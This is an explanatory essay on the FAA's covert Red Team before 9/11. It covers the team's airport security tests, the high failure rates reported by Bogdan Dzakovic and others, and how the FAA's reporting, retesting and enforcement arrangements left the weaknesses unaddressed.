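# The FAA Red Team's Warnings Before 9/11 and Why They Were Not Acted On

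## Airport security before 2001 and the creation of the Red Team

The Red Team was a unit of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that regulates civil aviation. Its agents secretly tested airport security by acting as terrorists might. Formally called the Special Assessments Team, it operated from 1990 until September 2001 with four to eight people at a time. It reported high failure rates throughout those years, but the weaknesses persisted. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, one of its team leaders, Bogdan Dzakovic, alleged that FAA managers had suppressed the findings to protect the airlines. Government investigators concluded that the managers had grossly mismanaged the programme but found no evidence of deliberate suppression.

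On the morning of the attacks, nineteen men hijacked four airliners and flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon. The fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after people on board resisted. Nearly 3,000 people died. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002), the department's internal watchdog, the Red Team stood down afterwards, and the President and the Secretary of Transportation asked the office to run similar covert tests in the meantime. In November 2001, Congress transferred passenger screening from the airlines to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA).

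### Who did what

Until 2001, no single organisation ran airport security. Jane Garvey, who headed the FAA from August 1997 to August 2002, told the 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2003) that airlines, airports and the FAA shared responsibility for it by statute. Airlines screened passengers and bags and protected whatever went onto their aircraft. Airports kept their grounds secure and provided law enforcement. The FAA wrote the rules and checked that the other two followed them.

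The FAA's *Semiannual Report to Congress on the Effectiveness of the Civil Aviation Security* (1991) sets out the same division in a table and adds passengers, who ultimately paid, mostly through their tickets. It also reports that more than 535 million people passed through checkpoints at US airports in the second half of 1989, and that screeners found 1,464 firearms. The rules applied to 119 US airlines and some 400 airports. The airlines had all adopted the same standard security programme, which the FAA had drawn up in consultation with the industry. The FAA had designated 18 of the airports "category X", which meant closer oversight.

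Airlines rarely used their own staff for screening. Kenneth Mead, the Transportation Department's Inspector General, told the 9/11 Commission in 2003 that they hired contractors, typically the lowest bidder. Screeners usually earned the minimum wage and had perhaps 15 hours of training, he said, and at some airports staff turnover ran at about 400 percent a year. Mead had earlier worked on aviation security at the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, and in August 2002 had reported on his investigation of Dzakovic's allegations. Security was a cost to the airlines, and they had strong reasons to spend little on it and to keep it from delaying passengers. In December 1989, GAO's *Proactive Management of FAA's Security Program Needed* had already pointed to wide differences in how well airlines screened and to the lack of any clearly defined performance standard.

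The FAA's Civil Aviation Security (CAS) division handled this work. Its field offices carried out scheduled and surprise inspections of airlines and airports. An inspector who found a violation could issue a warning, send a letter of correction (a written notice to fix the fault, without a fine) or seek a civil penalty. In theory, an airline could also lose its certificate. Between July and December 1989, the FAA closed 509 investigations of airlines, airports and individuals. It failed to substantiate 231 of them, settled 207 with warnings or letters, and imposed fines in 71. The fines totaled $139,193, an average of just under $2,000. The GAO auditors also had a more basic complaint, that inspectors had no guidance on how much testing or verification to do.

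### Pan Am 103

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The bomb was built into a radio cassette player and packed in a suitcase in the hold. The authorities believed it had probably gone aboard at Frankfurt, where the flight began. In August 1989 President George H. W. Bush set up a commission to study what had gone wrong. Much of its report, published the following May, described a failure to act on what inspectors already knew (President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism, 1990).

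Two months before the bombing, an FAA inspector examined Pan Am's operation in Frankfurt. The airline had no system for tracking bags that arrived from other carriers, and its passenger screening was confused. The inspector wrote that only a great deal of manual labour and "the tenuous threads of luck" held things together, but concluded that Pan Am appeared to be meeting the minimum FAA requirements. Both judgments may well have been sound, because an airline could satisfy the rules, as inspectors applied them, and still be highly vulnerable to a bomb.

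Pan Am could also break the rules without much consequence. FAA rules allowed an unaccompanied bag on an aircraft only after a physical search. Months before the bombing, Pan Am had stopped searching bags from other airlines or matching them to passengers, and was only X-raying them. Airport X-ray machines could not reliably detect Semtex, the plastic explosive that investigators believed the bombers had used. Pan Am officials said the FAA's director of security had approved the change verbally, which he denied. The FAA later proposed fining the airline $630,000, but did not cite it for replacing searches with X-rays.

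The FAA's handling of security faults at Frankfurt bears closely on the later history of the Red Team, because inspectors found faults months before the agency got them all corrected. They found numerous faults in January and February 1989, but the agency took no official action. In May they returned, found major violations and rated Pan Am "totally unsatisfactory". One inspector wrote in June that all the airline's passengers out of Frankfurt were "at great risk". Pan Am presented a plan, but an unannounced inspection in August found many of the same problems. In September the head of the FAA met privately with Pan Am's chief executive, and a team of senior managers flew to Frankfurt that evening. Within a week, nine months after the bombing, Pan Am had corrected every violation.

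The commission judged the US system "seriously flawed" and called the FAA a reactive agency, too preoccupied with the last event to plan for the next one. It thought stricter practice might well have prevented the bombing, but would not say that any one procedure would have stopped it, because nobody yet knew exactly how the bomb had got aboard. It made more than sixty recommendations and put enforcing existing rules ahead of writing new ones.

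The U.S. Congress included many of the recommendations in the *Aviation Security Improvement Act* (1990), and the Department of Transportation acted on others itself. The department's August 1996 progress list, *Recommendations of the President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism*, records the main changes. From July 1990, the head of FAA security reported directly to the agency's Administrator. Federal security managers started work at the category X airports in 1991. The security programme grew from 684 positions to 848 in one year.

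### The unit and its people

Garvey told the 9/11 Commission that the Red Team, too, was a result of the 1990 commission. This is roughly right, but no recommendation on the department's list calls for a covert unit. The closest is number 23, which calls for stronger FAA measures in several areas, including "testing of security systems." The actions listed under it concern baggage matching, X-rays and staff access, and in August 1996 the department did not yet consider it complete.

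The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), the independent agency that receives disclosures from federal employees and handled Dzakovic's, gives a more exact account based on the team's charter. According to the charter, the FAA created the unit in 1990 to keep promises that Admiral James Busey, then its Administrator, had made in testimony to the commission and to two House panels. The Red Team therefore grew out of commitments made under public pressure, and no evidence has come to light that Congress defined its job in law.

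Leo Boivin, the Red Team's manager, wrote its charter, the "Concept of Operations", in 1994, four years after the unit began work. The team's stated purpose was to "assess that aviation security requirements are applied and effective under actual operating ...". Frankfurt had shown that requirements could be applied without being effective, and the field offices were already checking whether they were applied. Tests were to be unannounced, and agents were to stop when they found a serious lapse. The charter did not specify what kinds of test to run, how to choose airports, what a report should contain, who should receive it or who should make sure problems were fixed. The Office of Inspector General found no other document governing the team. The team was generally not responsible for returning to check whether an airport had improved, although it sometimes did.

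The unit was based at CAS headquarters in Washington, separate from the field offices. It belonged to a larger special assessment staff that turned the team's findings into better security measures and long-range policy. Agents travelled to major airports in the United States and abroad, though foreign tests needed the host government's consent and several countries refused. A place on the team carried prestige within CAS. Eight agents would have made up less than one percent of the division's 848 positions in 1991.

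Boivin reported to the leadership of CAS. For much of the period, that meant Admiral Cathal Flynn, the Associate Administrator in charge of the division, who reported to the Administrator. On paper, an agent with a failed test to report was therefore only a few steps from the top of the FAA.

Dzakovic had joined the FAA in 1987 as an air marshal, one of the armed officers who fly undercover on passenger aircraft. By his own account, the agency was then recruiting people with military and police backgrounds to fight terrorism, after hijackers murdered a US Navy sailor aboard TWA Flight 847 in 1985. He moved to the Red Team in 1995. Steve Elson, a former leader of the team, had reached similar conclusions about security, and years before the attacks they took their concerns to the Inspector General's office and later to the GAO.

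Dzakovic thought the agency's best chance of reform had passed before he joined the unit. He told the 9/11 Commission that Orlo Steele, a retired Marine general who took over FAA security in about 1990, had been changing its culture, and that the FAA rescinded many of Steele's orders the day after he resigned. This is one man's memory of events a decade earlier, and he was in open dispute with his employer, so his account deserves limited weight.

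### Compliance tests, adversarial tests and red-team analysis

FAA field offices also tested checkpoints, and according to Dzakovic their results looked much better than the Red Team's. Much of the difference came from the method. The field offices ran compliance tests, which follow a standard procedure that the people being tested know in advance. Agents had to place a simulated bomb in an uncluttered bag, turned so that the X-ray operator would readily see it. Mead said it would be "kind of hard to miss". The tests were this easy for a legal reason. The airline was responsible for its screeners' mistakes, but the FAA could fine it only if the test matched criteria the airline's contractor already knew. Otherwise the fine would have been unfair and open to challenge.

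In an adversarial test, the tester does what an attacker would do instead of following a set procedure, so the Red Team hid its simulated bombs among the contents of a normally packed suitcase. This was a much better measure of how a checkpoint would fare against a real terrorist, but the FAA held that findings obtained this way could not support a civil penalty.

Despite its name, red-team analysis means reasoning on paper about how an enemy might attack, rather than testing defenses covertly. The 1990 commission wanted the FAA to do more of this kind of thinking and to anticipate the next generation of terrorist weapons. In May 1991 the Administrator approved a written review of threats to civil aviation to guide the agency's research. Analysis can consider attacks that nobody has yet attempted, but it cannot show whether the screeners at a particular gate will notice a gun. Covert tests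 can measure how well screeners detect weapons, but only for the methods the testers think to try.

### Calls for more testing in 1996 and 1997

On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, New York, killing all 230 people aboard. According to the FAA's *A Historical Perspective*, suspicion first fell on terrorists, and an accidental fuel tank explosion began to seem more likely only later that year. By then, President Clinton had set up a commission under Vice President Al Gore, and aviation security was back in the news.

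That autumn, Congress passed an FAA authorisation act that required the FAA and the FBI to assess threats and vulnerabilities together at every high-risk airport at least once every three years. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security went further. In its initial report of September 1996 and its final report of February 1997, it asked the FAA to increase "red team" testing and make it a regular part of each airport's security plan. The commission wanted frequent, sophisticated attempts to evade security measures, to find weaknesses before a capable enemy did. It said this would take significantly more people than the FAA then had assigned to it.

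The final report notes that the FAA was hiring 300 new special agents to test airport security. Few of them could have joined the Red Team, which never had more than about eight members, according to the Office of Inspector General. Presumably most went to the field offices, where agents followed the standard procedure for tests.

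## What the Red Team tested and what it found

FAA inspectors' tests were already easy before the Red Team existed. Mead (1987), then at GAO, told a House subcommittee in *FAA's Preboard Passenger Screening Process* that inspectors could put only two or three other items in the bag with the weapon, such as a sweater, a book and a shirt, none of them metal. Screeners in some places also knew the inspectors by sight, and the FAA acknowledged that a high detection rate could mean they had simply recognised the tester.

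Even so, screeners missed a lot. In about 700 X-ray tests in 1978, they missed 13 percent of the test weapons, a result that both the FAA and the airlines called "significant and alarming". In 1981 and 1982, when the tests also covered metal detectors, the miss rates were 11 and 17 percent. GAO's *Aviation Security* (1987) reports that screeners missed 496 of 2,419 test objects, or 20 percent, in a larger round of tests between September and December 1986. In that round, detection rates at 28 major airports ranged from 34 to 99 percent.

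GAO staff also watched a mock pipe bomb get through screening. The X-ray operator spotted it, but the colleague who searched the bag did not recognise it as a weapon, put it back and let the tester go on to the gate.

The rise in the share of test objects missed, from 13 to 20 percent, is weak evidence that screeners were getting worse, because each round of tests used a different approach and sample size. But by late 1986 screeners were missing one test object in five under conditions that favoured them.

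### Easy bags and hard bags

The Red Team's cluttered suitcases were harder to screen because the contents of a full bag overlap on an X-ray screen, and the operator has to pick out the parts of a bomb from behind shoes, chargers and toiletries. The field offices' test measured roughly whether a screener was paying attention and knew what the standard object looked like, while the Red Team's measured whether the screener could find a bomb that somebody had tried to hide. A screener could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other without either result being wrong.

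By the late 1990s, field agents were also running some harder tests with what the FAA called improvised explosive devices, which were simulated bombs made from off-the-shelf parts. The FAA could fine an airline up to $11,000 when its screeners missed a standard test object, but it regarded the improvised devices as a training tool and imposed no fine for missing them.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2000) found that the FAA had been measuring its progress by combining the results of tests with standard objects and tests with improvised devices. In fiscal year 1999, agents used standard objects in a larger share of tests than the year before. The combined detection rate rose, although screeners had become worse at finding both kinds of object. In a hypothetical case, if screeners found 80 percent of standard objects and 30 percent of improvised devices in equal numbers of tests, the combined rate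 would be 55 percent. If those rates fell to 78 and 28 percent the next year, but four-fifths of the tests used standard objects, the combined rate would rise to 68 percent. FAA officials told GAO that agents in the field chose which objects to use, and that headquarters had not known the mix would change.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2001), testimony to a Senate committee nine days after the attacks, reported that detection rates kept declining between 1991 and 1999, and that they dropped further as tests came closer to what a terrorist might try.

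GAO could not publish the detection rates, but it did report on a joint test that the FAA and a foreign government ran in 1998, using the same objects and procedures in both countries. The foreign screeners detected more than twice as many objects as the American screeners. Even if the foreign screeners detected every object, the American screeners found fewer than half of them. In the FAA's 1986 tests, American screeners had found about 80 percent.

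### Where the figures come from

Since 1997 the FAA had treated its test results as "sensitive security information", which it could withhold from the public. GAO put the recent figures in a restricted companion report. *U.S. Security Screeners Must Improve Performance at Airport Checkpoints* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2001) gives that report's title as "Screeners Continue to Have Difficulty Detecting Dangerous Objects". The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General had the Red Team's mission files when it investigated Dzakovic's allegations, but it left restricted data out of its report. The report confirmed that failure rates were high throughout the team's existence but gave almost no numbers.

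Most of the publicly available figures come from Bogdan Dzakovic. In early 2002 he listed four campaigns and their results in *The Paul Revere Forum*. He gave the 9/11 Commission a longer list in May 2003, in his *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic* (2003). He took part in much of the testing and led some of it, so he had firsthand knowledge. But he was also accusing his managers of a cover-up, and except for Frankfurt, no published document gives the counts behind his percentages.

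| Red Team test | Date | Public result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked bags at Frankfurt | 1996 | No detections in 31 tests | FAA letter described by the U.S. Office of Special Counsel; Dzakovic |
| Checkpoints at a number of US airports | 1997–98 | Guns and bombs got through at least 85% of the time in most cases, 97% at one airport | Dzakovic |
| Firearms at checkpoints, nationwide | Several years before 2001 | More than two-thirds got through | Dzakovic |
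| Access control at one US airport | 1998, by his account | About 85% of attempts succeeded | Dzakovic |
| A second European airport | 2000–01 | "Equally abysmal"; no figure | Dzakovic |
| CTX explosives scanners at US airports | 1998–2001 | Low detection; no figure | Dzakovic |

At the request of the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, the Inspector General's staff reviewed a binder of the Red Team's statistics and found four regular kinds of test. Agents checked whether airlines removed the bag of a passenger who failed to board, whether screeners dealt with opaque objects in checked bags, whether checkpoints followed the airlines' standard security programme, and whether CTX machines found bombs. Managers also ordered special projects, such as comparisons of old and new screening systems in 1992, 1996 and 1997 and an evaluation of explosive-detection dogs in 2000.

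### Frankfurt, 1996

The Frankfurt campaign is the best documented. On 21 May 1996 Admiral Flynn, the head of CAS, described it in a letter to the German authorities. The team had planned to test the X-ray screening of checked bags 60 times, each time with a simulated bomb in a suitcase. Screeners detected none of the first 13. The FAA suspended the tests to give the US airlines a chance to improve, and the team resumed a few months later. Screeners missed the next 18, and Flynn ended the project with 29 tests left. Dzakovic, who did not name the airport in his public statements, also counted 31 successes in 31 attempts. The Village Voice later reported only the first 13.

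The Inspector General's staff told the Office of Special Counsel that the FAA's CAS had expected a poor result and had sent the team to get one, because it wanted data that would persuade Congress to pay for better explosives detection. X-ray machines at the time produced poor black-and-white images, and operators struggled to tell objects apart in a cluttered suitcase.

Thirty-one tests is a small number, but a run with no detections at all still says a good deal. Let *p* be the probability that screeners detect any one of these bags, and assume that each test is independent of the others. The probability that they miss all 31 is then (1 − *p*)^31. The 95 percent upper bound on the detection rate is the value of *p* at which that probability drops to 5 percent:

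(1 − *p*)^31 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/31) ≈ 0.092

If the true detection rate had been above about 9 percent, a run of 31 misses would have occurred less than one time in twenty. The misses are consistent with a rate of zero, but also with a rate of 5 percent, which would produce such a run about one time in five. They rule out a rate of 80 percent, like the one in the FAA's domestic tests of 1986.

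The same formula puts the upper bound on the detection rate at about 21 percent after the first 13 tests. The bound would have dropped to about 5 percent if the team had run all 60 without a detection. The 29 tests the team did not run because it stopped early would have made the estimate more precise, but they probably would not have changed any decision.

The bound accounts only for chance, and it assumes the tests were independent, which they probably were not entirely. The same airlines, machines and perhaps screeners handled many of the bags, and the agents may well have packed them in similar ways. If the 31 tests were only as informative as ten independent ones, the bound would be about 26 percent.

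It also applies only to difficult bags going through old machines at one airport. It doesn't show how often Frankfurt would have detected a crudely packed bomb, or what the detection rate was at any other airport. Frankfurt is also a poor basis for estimating an average, since the FAA went there expecting failure. The tests concerned bombs in checked luggage, so they don't directly show whether a checkpoint would have stopped a gun or a knife.

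The 31 misses don't show how much the operators were at fault and how much their equipment was. Dzakovic blamed inattentive operators, while the Inspector General's staff pointed to the quality of the images. Sending easy bags through the same machines would have helped to settle this. If operators had caught those but missed the cluttered ones, the images or the difficulty of the task would have been the more likely cause. If they had missed both, poor attention or training would have been more likely. The later tests slightly favour the equipment explanation, because the airlines knew they had failed and had months to respond, yet their screeners still missed all 18 bags. This is far from conclusive, since the airlines may have done very little in those months.

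Dzakovic told the 9/11 Commission that results at the second European airport were just as bad in 2000 and 2001, although it had the latest bomb detection equipment. If he was right, new machines alone did not solve the problem. However, he did not name the airport or say how many tests the team ran there.

### Domestic checkpoints, 1997–98

According to the Inspector General's staff, the operations branch of CAS requested the nationwide checkpoint tests to help determine whether the results from the FAA's own field offices were valid. Someone at headquarters evidently had doubts about those results before Dzakovic made his own doubts public.

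He told the 9/11 Commission that the Red Team's results were basically "the inverse" of the field offices'. If a field office reported that an airport detected 90 percent of test objects, the Red Team would find that it detected about 10 percent, and at one airport the figure was about 3 percent. In his statement the year before, he had said that the team's mock attackers succeeded 97 percent of the time at one airport and at least 85 percent of the time in most cases.

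The two accounts roughly agree, though the figures of 90 and 10 percent seem more like an illustration than results from a particular airport. He did not say how many tests the team ran, at how many airports, or how many involved guns or bombs. Without those counts, nobody can calculate a margin of error like the one for Frankfurt.

Firearms seem to have been somewhat easier to catch than the full mix of weapons. Dzakovic said that more than two-thirds of the guns got past security in a national Red Team study, and that the FAA then cancelled testing with firearms. He dated the study only to "several years" before the attacks. Metal detectors give screeners a second chance to catch a gun carried on the body, which may explain part of the difference.

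Steve Elson, who worked in FAA security from 1992 to 1999, gave a similar overall figure. Salon (2004) reports that he and his colleagues got suspicious objects through nine times out of ten. His account partly supports Dzakovic's, but it is not an independent measurement because the two men drew on the same programme and had campaigned together for years.

The Village Voice reported still higher numbers, without giving a source. It said the Red Team had succeeded in 446 of 450 attempts to breach security at San Francisco airport by 1998, and that unauthorised people had got through in three out of five attempts in a 1993 report. The San Francisco figure needs better evidence before anyone relies on it, because Dzakovic did not mention those tests in either of his statements and 450 attempts at one airport would have been a very large project for a unit of eight. The newspaper also quoted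 an internal airline memo that helps show the methods used. It described testers who repeatedly got past screening with a gun under a belt buckle and another inside a laptop.

The Inspector General's covert tests after the attacks, which used techniques similar to the Red Team's, provide a better cross-check. AccessWDUN's *Guns and knives got through airport checkpoints after Sept. 11, inspector says* (2002), citing an unnamed person familiar with the results, reported that screeners at 32 airports missed 70 percent of knives, 60 percent of simulated explosives and 30 percent of guns. These failure rates are high, but well below Dzakovic's. Screeners were presumably more alert in the months after the hijackings, and the test objects may have differed. The comparison supports his claim that testers could get past most checkpoints most of the time in realistic tests, at least with explosives,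 but gives less support to the idea that a detection rate of 10 percent or lower was normal.

### Getting to the aircraft by another route

An attacker could avoid the checkpoint by using a staff door. Dzakovic said he led tests in 1998 at a major US airport whose computer-controlled access system had cost millions of dollars, and that his team got past it about 85 percent of the time. The date is uncertain because the Inspector General's staff found limited access control tests in the team's records for 1994, 1995 and 1997 but listed none for 1998. He may have misremembered the year, or the records may have been incomplete.

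Other testers found the same weakness and published their numbers. Mead (2003), in *Statement Before the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States*, reported that his staff tested eight major US airports in late 1998 and early 1999. They got into secure areas in 68 percent of their attempts and then boarded aircraft 117 times. Most of those boardings would have failed if employees had taken simple steps, such as making sure doors closed behind them. The official summary of *Airport Access Control* (1999), the audit based on these tests, blamed airports, airlines, their employees and the FAA, whose policies had contributed.

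Airport security did somewhat better in later tests. Between December 1999 and March 2000, staff from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reached secure areas more than 30 percent of the time. The FAA ran its own tests at ten airports in December and January, and the Inspector General's office reported that FAA agents reached secure areas without a challenge 40 percent of the time. The drop from 68 percent suggests that airport staff became more careful once they knew people were checking, although the airports and methods may not have been the same.

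In the spring of 2000, GAO reported that its investigators had posed as armed police officers at two airports, using badges and credentials they made with commercial software and material from the internet. Staff gave them law enforcement boarding passes and waved them around the checkpoints. They could have carried guns or explosives to the gate without anyone searching them.

Weak access control is the Red Team finding with the strongest independent support. The Inspector General's figure of 68 percent is lower than Dzakovic's 85 percent, but it covers eight airports instead of one, and the people who measured it had no part in his dispute with the FAA.

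### Baggage matching and image projection

Some tests were hard to interpret, even for the people who ran them. In April 1998 Carrie Hancasky, a Red Team agent, booked a flight from Miami to Barbados with a stop in San Juan, Puerto Rico. She left the aircraft at San Juan and did not return. The airline should have noticed she was missing and taken her suitcase off the flight, since a bomber might check a bag and then walk away. A power cut had disabled the airline's automatic system for matching passengers to bags, and the airline said it had matched them by hand. Dzakovic counted the test as a failure. FAA agents in San Juan later found that her bag had never left Miami, so the airline had no suitcase to remove, although it had still broken the rules for matching by hand.

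That winter the team helped study Threat Image Projection (TIP), software that shows fictional weapons on X-ray screens to train and measure screeners. In Reno, Nevada, agents used physical objects to test the five screeners with the best TIP scores and the five with the worst. If TIP measured real skill, the first group should have done better. Dzakovic said that one of the five with the worst scores did exceptionally well. But the screening company had collected the scores well before the Red Team's tests, so a screener could have improved in between. With that gap and only ten people, the study could not show much either way. The FAA's Technical Center ran a fuller evaluation in 2000 and found TIP useful as an additional measure of performance.

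### The CTX tests

Dzakovic said that from 1998 almost all of the team's domestic work was testing CTX machines. These car-sized scanners searched checked bags for explosives, using the same CT technology as hospital scanners, and cost about $1 million each. From 1997 airlines were required to scan a passenger's checked bags only if a computer system called CAPPS had selected that passenger and a working machine and a trained operator were available.

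Dzakovic said detection was poor from the first undercover tests until a few weeks before the attacks, but the true rate was classified. The Los Angeles Times' *Bag Scanning System Called Easily Foiled* noted that it was unclear whether the fault lay with the machines, their operators, or the way the two worked together. The Inspector General had called the machines effective and said that operators could make mistakes in the few moments they had to judge a suspicious bag. But James O'Bryon, a Pentagon official who had overseen FAA tests of the equipment, told Congress in October 2001 that the government had based its detection standards on what the machines could achieve. He said that few or no machines would have passed if the standards had been a couple of percentage points tighter.

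Dzakovic told the Office of Special Counsel that Red Team agents could officially report CTX results only from working machines. When a machine was out of order and agents tested whatever the airline did instead, they recorded it as a "non-test". The Inspector General's staff said airlines had no back-up system for CTX at the time. An airport whose machine was often broken would therefore have been more vulnerable than its CTX score suggested.

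In August 1999 Boivin, the team's manager, told agents to contact the local FAA security manager before CTX tests. Dzakovic said that screeners detected every test bomb on his next two trips, and that the detection rate fell back to its usual low level once he stopped giving notice. The Inspector General's staff compared all the CTX tests from before and after the instruction and found that the failure rate rose slightly after it. They also found that screeners had detected every test bomb on some of Dzakovic's earlier missions, when he gave no notice.

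Neither comparison settles whether notice made a difference. The smaller one covers only two trips, too few to be conclusive because perfect results had happened before. In the larger one, agents did not follow the instruction consistently, and Dzakovic said the team had moved to harder test objects in the same period. A fair test would have used the same objects throughout and compared trips on which an agent actually gave notice with trips on which nobody did.

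## What happened to a finding after it was reported

The Red Team's managers did receive its figures, whatever doubts remain about them. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reviewed the unit's records and found that agents had sent CAS headquarters a written report on every trip. But a report could make flying safer only if somebody then worked out who was responsible, got the problem fixed, tested again and recorded the result. The FAA usually got only as far as asking for a fix.

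### From the airport to the airline and back

If an agent took a simulated bomb through a checkpoint in a full suitcase and the screener missed it, the agent described the failure in the trip report, which went to CAS headquarters in Washington. Staff there sent a summary to the field office responsible for the airport and left it to decide what to do. One of the air carrier liaisons at headquarters also sent the airline a letter of correction, and the airline replied to headquarters.

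The field office typically received neither the letter nor the reply. Its inspectors oversaw the airport from day to day, so they were best placed to check whether an airline had kept a promise such as retraining the screeners on the morning shift. But they knew only in general terms that the checkpoint had failed, and not what the airline had promised to do about it. Headquarters had the reply on file but did not track whether airlines fixed the faults.

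Red Team agents usually heard nothing about a finding after they reported it, so they could not tell whether an airline had ignored the fault or had tried and failed to fix it. An airline that had ignored a fault needed more pressure, while a failed fix called for a different remedy.

The Office of Inspector General concluded that screening companies would have performed consistently better if FAA headquarters had coordinated and tracked corrections. But corrections can fail even when they are tracked, so the office's evidence supports only the weaker claim that, without tracking, the FAA could not learn which ones worked.

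Admiral James Loy, who ran the TSA when the U.S. Office of Special Counsel reviewed the case in 2003, was harsher, describing the old system as "sending reports to headquarters that were never acted upon". That overstates the problem, because headquarters did write to the airlines. By then, the TSA had set up a system to track the recommendations from its covert tests. It also planned to follow up with officials who did not answer in time and to keep a database for comparing an airport's results over the years. The FAA could have done all of this in the 1990s with ordinary office software.

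The finding from the baggage-matching test at San Juan in April 1998 reached the airline by a shorter route. The Red Team's report notes that the local field unit received the details. The unit investigated and sent the airline a letter of correction for its faulty manual matching. Its staff therefore knew what the test had found, what had actually happened and what the airline had to fix. They were in a position to check whether the airline's matching improved, though no published record shows whether it did.

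The FAA had no written procedures for using Red Team reports to improve security, so nothing required staff to handle a finding as they had at San Juan. What happened to each finding presumably depended on who handled it.

### Testing again

Repeating a failed test is the surest way to learn whether an airline has fixed a checkpoint. The Red Team was generally not responsible for doing this, but it did return to some airports. It tested at London Heathrow in 1996, 1999 and 2001, and went back to San Juan in each of the three years after the 1998 tests.

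Dzakovic said that agents made these return trips to run different kinds of test, not to see whether anything had improved. When the Office of Special Counsel asked about this, the Inspector General's staff could cite one return trip that the team had scheduled specifically as a follow-up, based on a handwritten note in a mission folder. They had not checked what agents tested on the other trips because they had already concluded that retesting was not part of the team's job. The Red Team did repeat a failed test at Frankfurt in 1996, but nobody has established how often it did so elsewhere.

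The Red Team had no duty to retest the checkpoints that failed. CAS left follow-up to the field offices, whose standard test could not show whether a checkpoint had fixed the problem. A checkpoint that had missed a bomb in a cluttered bag might find one in an uncluttered bag the following week without having improved. By the late 1990s some field agents carried harder test objects, which would have been more useful, but agents could choose whether to use them.

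In fairness to the managers, proper retesting would have taken a lot of work. If a remedy had raised a checkpoint's detection rate for well-hidden bombs from 10 to 30 percent, agents would have needed about 60 tests before it and 60 after to have an 80 percent chance of confirming the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A unit of eight could not have done this at every major airport, but it could have done it at a few. It could also have combined smaller numbers of tests from airports where the airlines had tried the same remedy, though this would have required a record of what each airline had tried.

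### Why realistic tests could not lead to fines

The FAA thought it could issue nothing stronger than a letter of correction based on a Red Team test alone, because the team's methods went beyond the criteria that screening contractors knew. As a result, airlines had less to lose by failing tests that more closely resembled an attack.

Difficult tests could still be fair if airlines knew the criteria in advance. The FAA could in principle have told airlines that, from a certain date, its inspectors would hide test objects among the ordinary contents of a full bag, and that it would fine airlines whose screeners missed them. Airlines would have known the standard, but not when a test would take place or which bag would contain the object.

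Changing the standard would have been slow, however. Flynn (2004) wrote in *Statement of Cathal L. Flynn to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks* that any substantial permanent addition to the security regulations had to go through "cumbersome and time-consuming" public rulemaking. The Administrator could impose emergency measures much faster, often with immediate effect, but Flynn did not think the FAA could maintain adequate security through temporary orders. A realistic standard would also have put most airlines in violation on the first day, if detection rates were close to as low as the Red Team reported.

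The Office of Inspector General listed fines and letters of correction among the actions the FAA took in response to Red Team findings, but it did not explain how this fits with the FAA's view that the findings could not support a fine. Most likely, a finding sometimes prompted a field office to investigate and collect its own evidence. Boivin described a similar process when he told investigators that he would have sent a serious report from San Juan to the local office for investigation and possible enforcement. There are no public figures for how often this led to a fine.

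The FAA ran many tests that could lead to enforcement. According to Flynn, in fiscal year 2000 it carried out 14,000 compliance tests and 12,382 inspections of airline stations, airports and checkpoints in the United States. He described these as part of an intensive programme that supported enforcement, and said that the FAA gave the results to the airlines and, in closed sessions, to congressional committees. He did not mention the Red Team by name, and a unit of four to eight people can have produced only a small fraction of those results.

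Mead told the 9/11 Commission that even the fines the FAA did impose were "a cost of doing business", and Garvey agreed. Simple arithmetic shows why they might have been. An airline saves money by improving its screening only if the fines it avoids come to more than the improvement costs. If inspectors test a checkpoint *n* times a year, better screening raises the detection rate by *d*, and each miss costs a fine of *F*, then:

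annual saving = *n* × *d* × *F*

If the FAA tested an airline's screeners 20 times a year and fined it the maximum of $11,000 for every miss, raising the detection rate by 20 percentage points would save the airline $44,000 a year. Giving 20 full-time screeners a raise of $2 an hour would cost it about $83,000. The numbers of tests and screeners are hypothetical, and the savings would be smaller if the FAA imposed less than the maximum fine. Red Team tests carried no fine, so the airline saved nothing by doing better on them, however many the team ran.

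Airlines had reasons besides fines to care about security, above all the risk of losing an aircraft and everyone aboard, but that risk may have seemed remote to an executive setting next year's budget. Bad publicity might have worked better than fines, but the FAA withheld the test results from the public.

Mead asked the commissioners, "What is FAA going to do? Fire them?" The agency could in theory revoke an airline's certificate, but a threat to ground a major carrier because its contractor's staff had missed a test object had little credibility. Garvey said this lack of leverage was why the FAA had wanted a rule letting it regulate the screening companies directly.

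### What the FAA did about Frankfurt

The public record is clearest about what followed the Frankfurt campaign of 1996. The FAA paused after the first 13 misses and then had the team repeat the test, which came close to a full follow-through. The second round also produced no detections, so the agency knew that giving the airlines time to improve was not enough.

Robert Blunk, who ran CAS operations in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, then tried a more direct remedy. According to the Inspector General's staff, whose account the Office of Special Counsel passed on, he and his inspectors trained the airlines' screeners with still X-ray images of every test bag that had held a dummy bomb. This was sensible because the screeners could study exactly what they had missed. But they might have learned to recognise those particular bags and still missed others, so a fair check of the training would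 have used newly packed bags.

Dzakovic (2003) wrote in *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic to the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks* that the team never went back to the airport to retest its security. No published result shows whether the training worked.

Blunk also met the most senior official in the German transport ministry to argue for a "multi-layer approach", using several kinds of security check instead of one. Germany agreed to adopt it after seeing the test results. The Inspector General's staff added that Germany now had a reputation for highly refined security, though that is much weaker evidence than a test would be.

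Extra layers also help only if each works reasonably well. Three independent checks that each catch 10 percent of bombs still let about 73 percent through, while three that each catch half let through only about 13 percent. The German authorities may well have added good checks, but we can't tell how many bombs those checks would have caught just from knowing they were added.

CAS also used the Frankfurt results as it had planned, to argue for better equipment. Blunk and Flynn both told the Office of Inspector General that they had cited the German results when pushing for more advanced technology to screen checked bags. For headquarters, the campaign had therefore served its purpose once the failures were recorded, which may help explain why nobody hurried to retest. If managers believed the old X-ray machines were the problem, more tests on the same machines would only have confirmed what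 they already believed.

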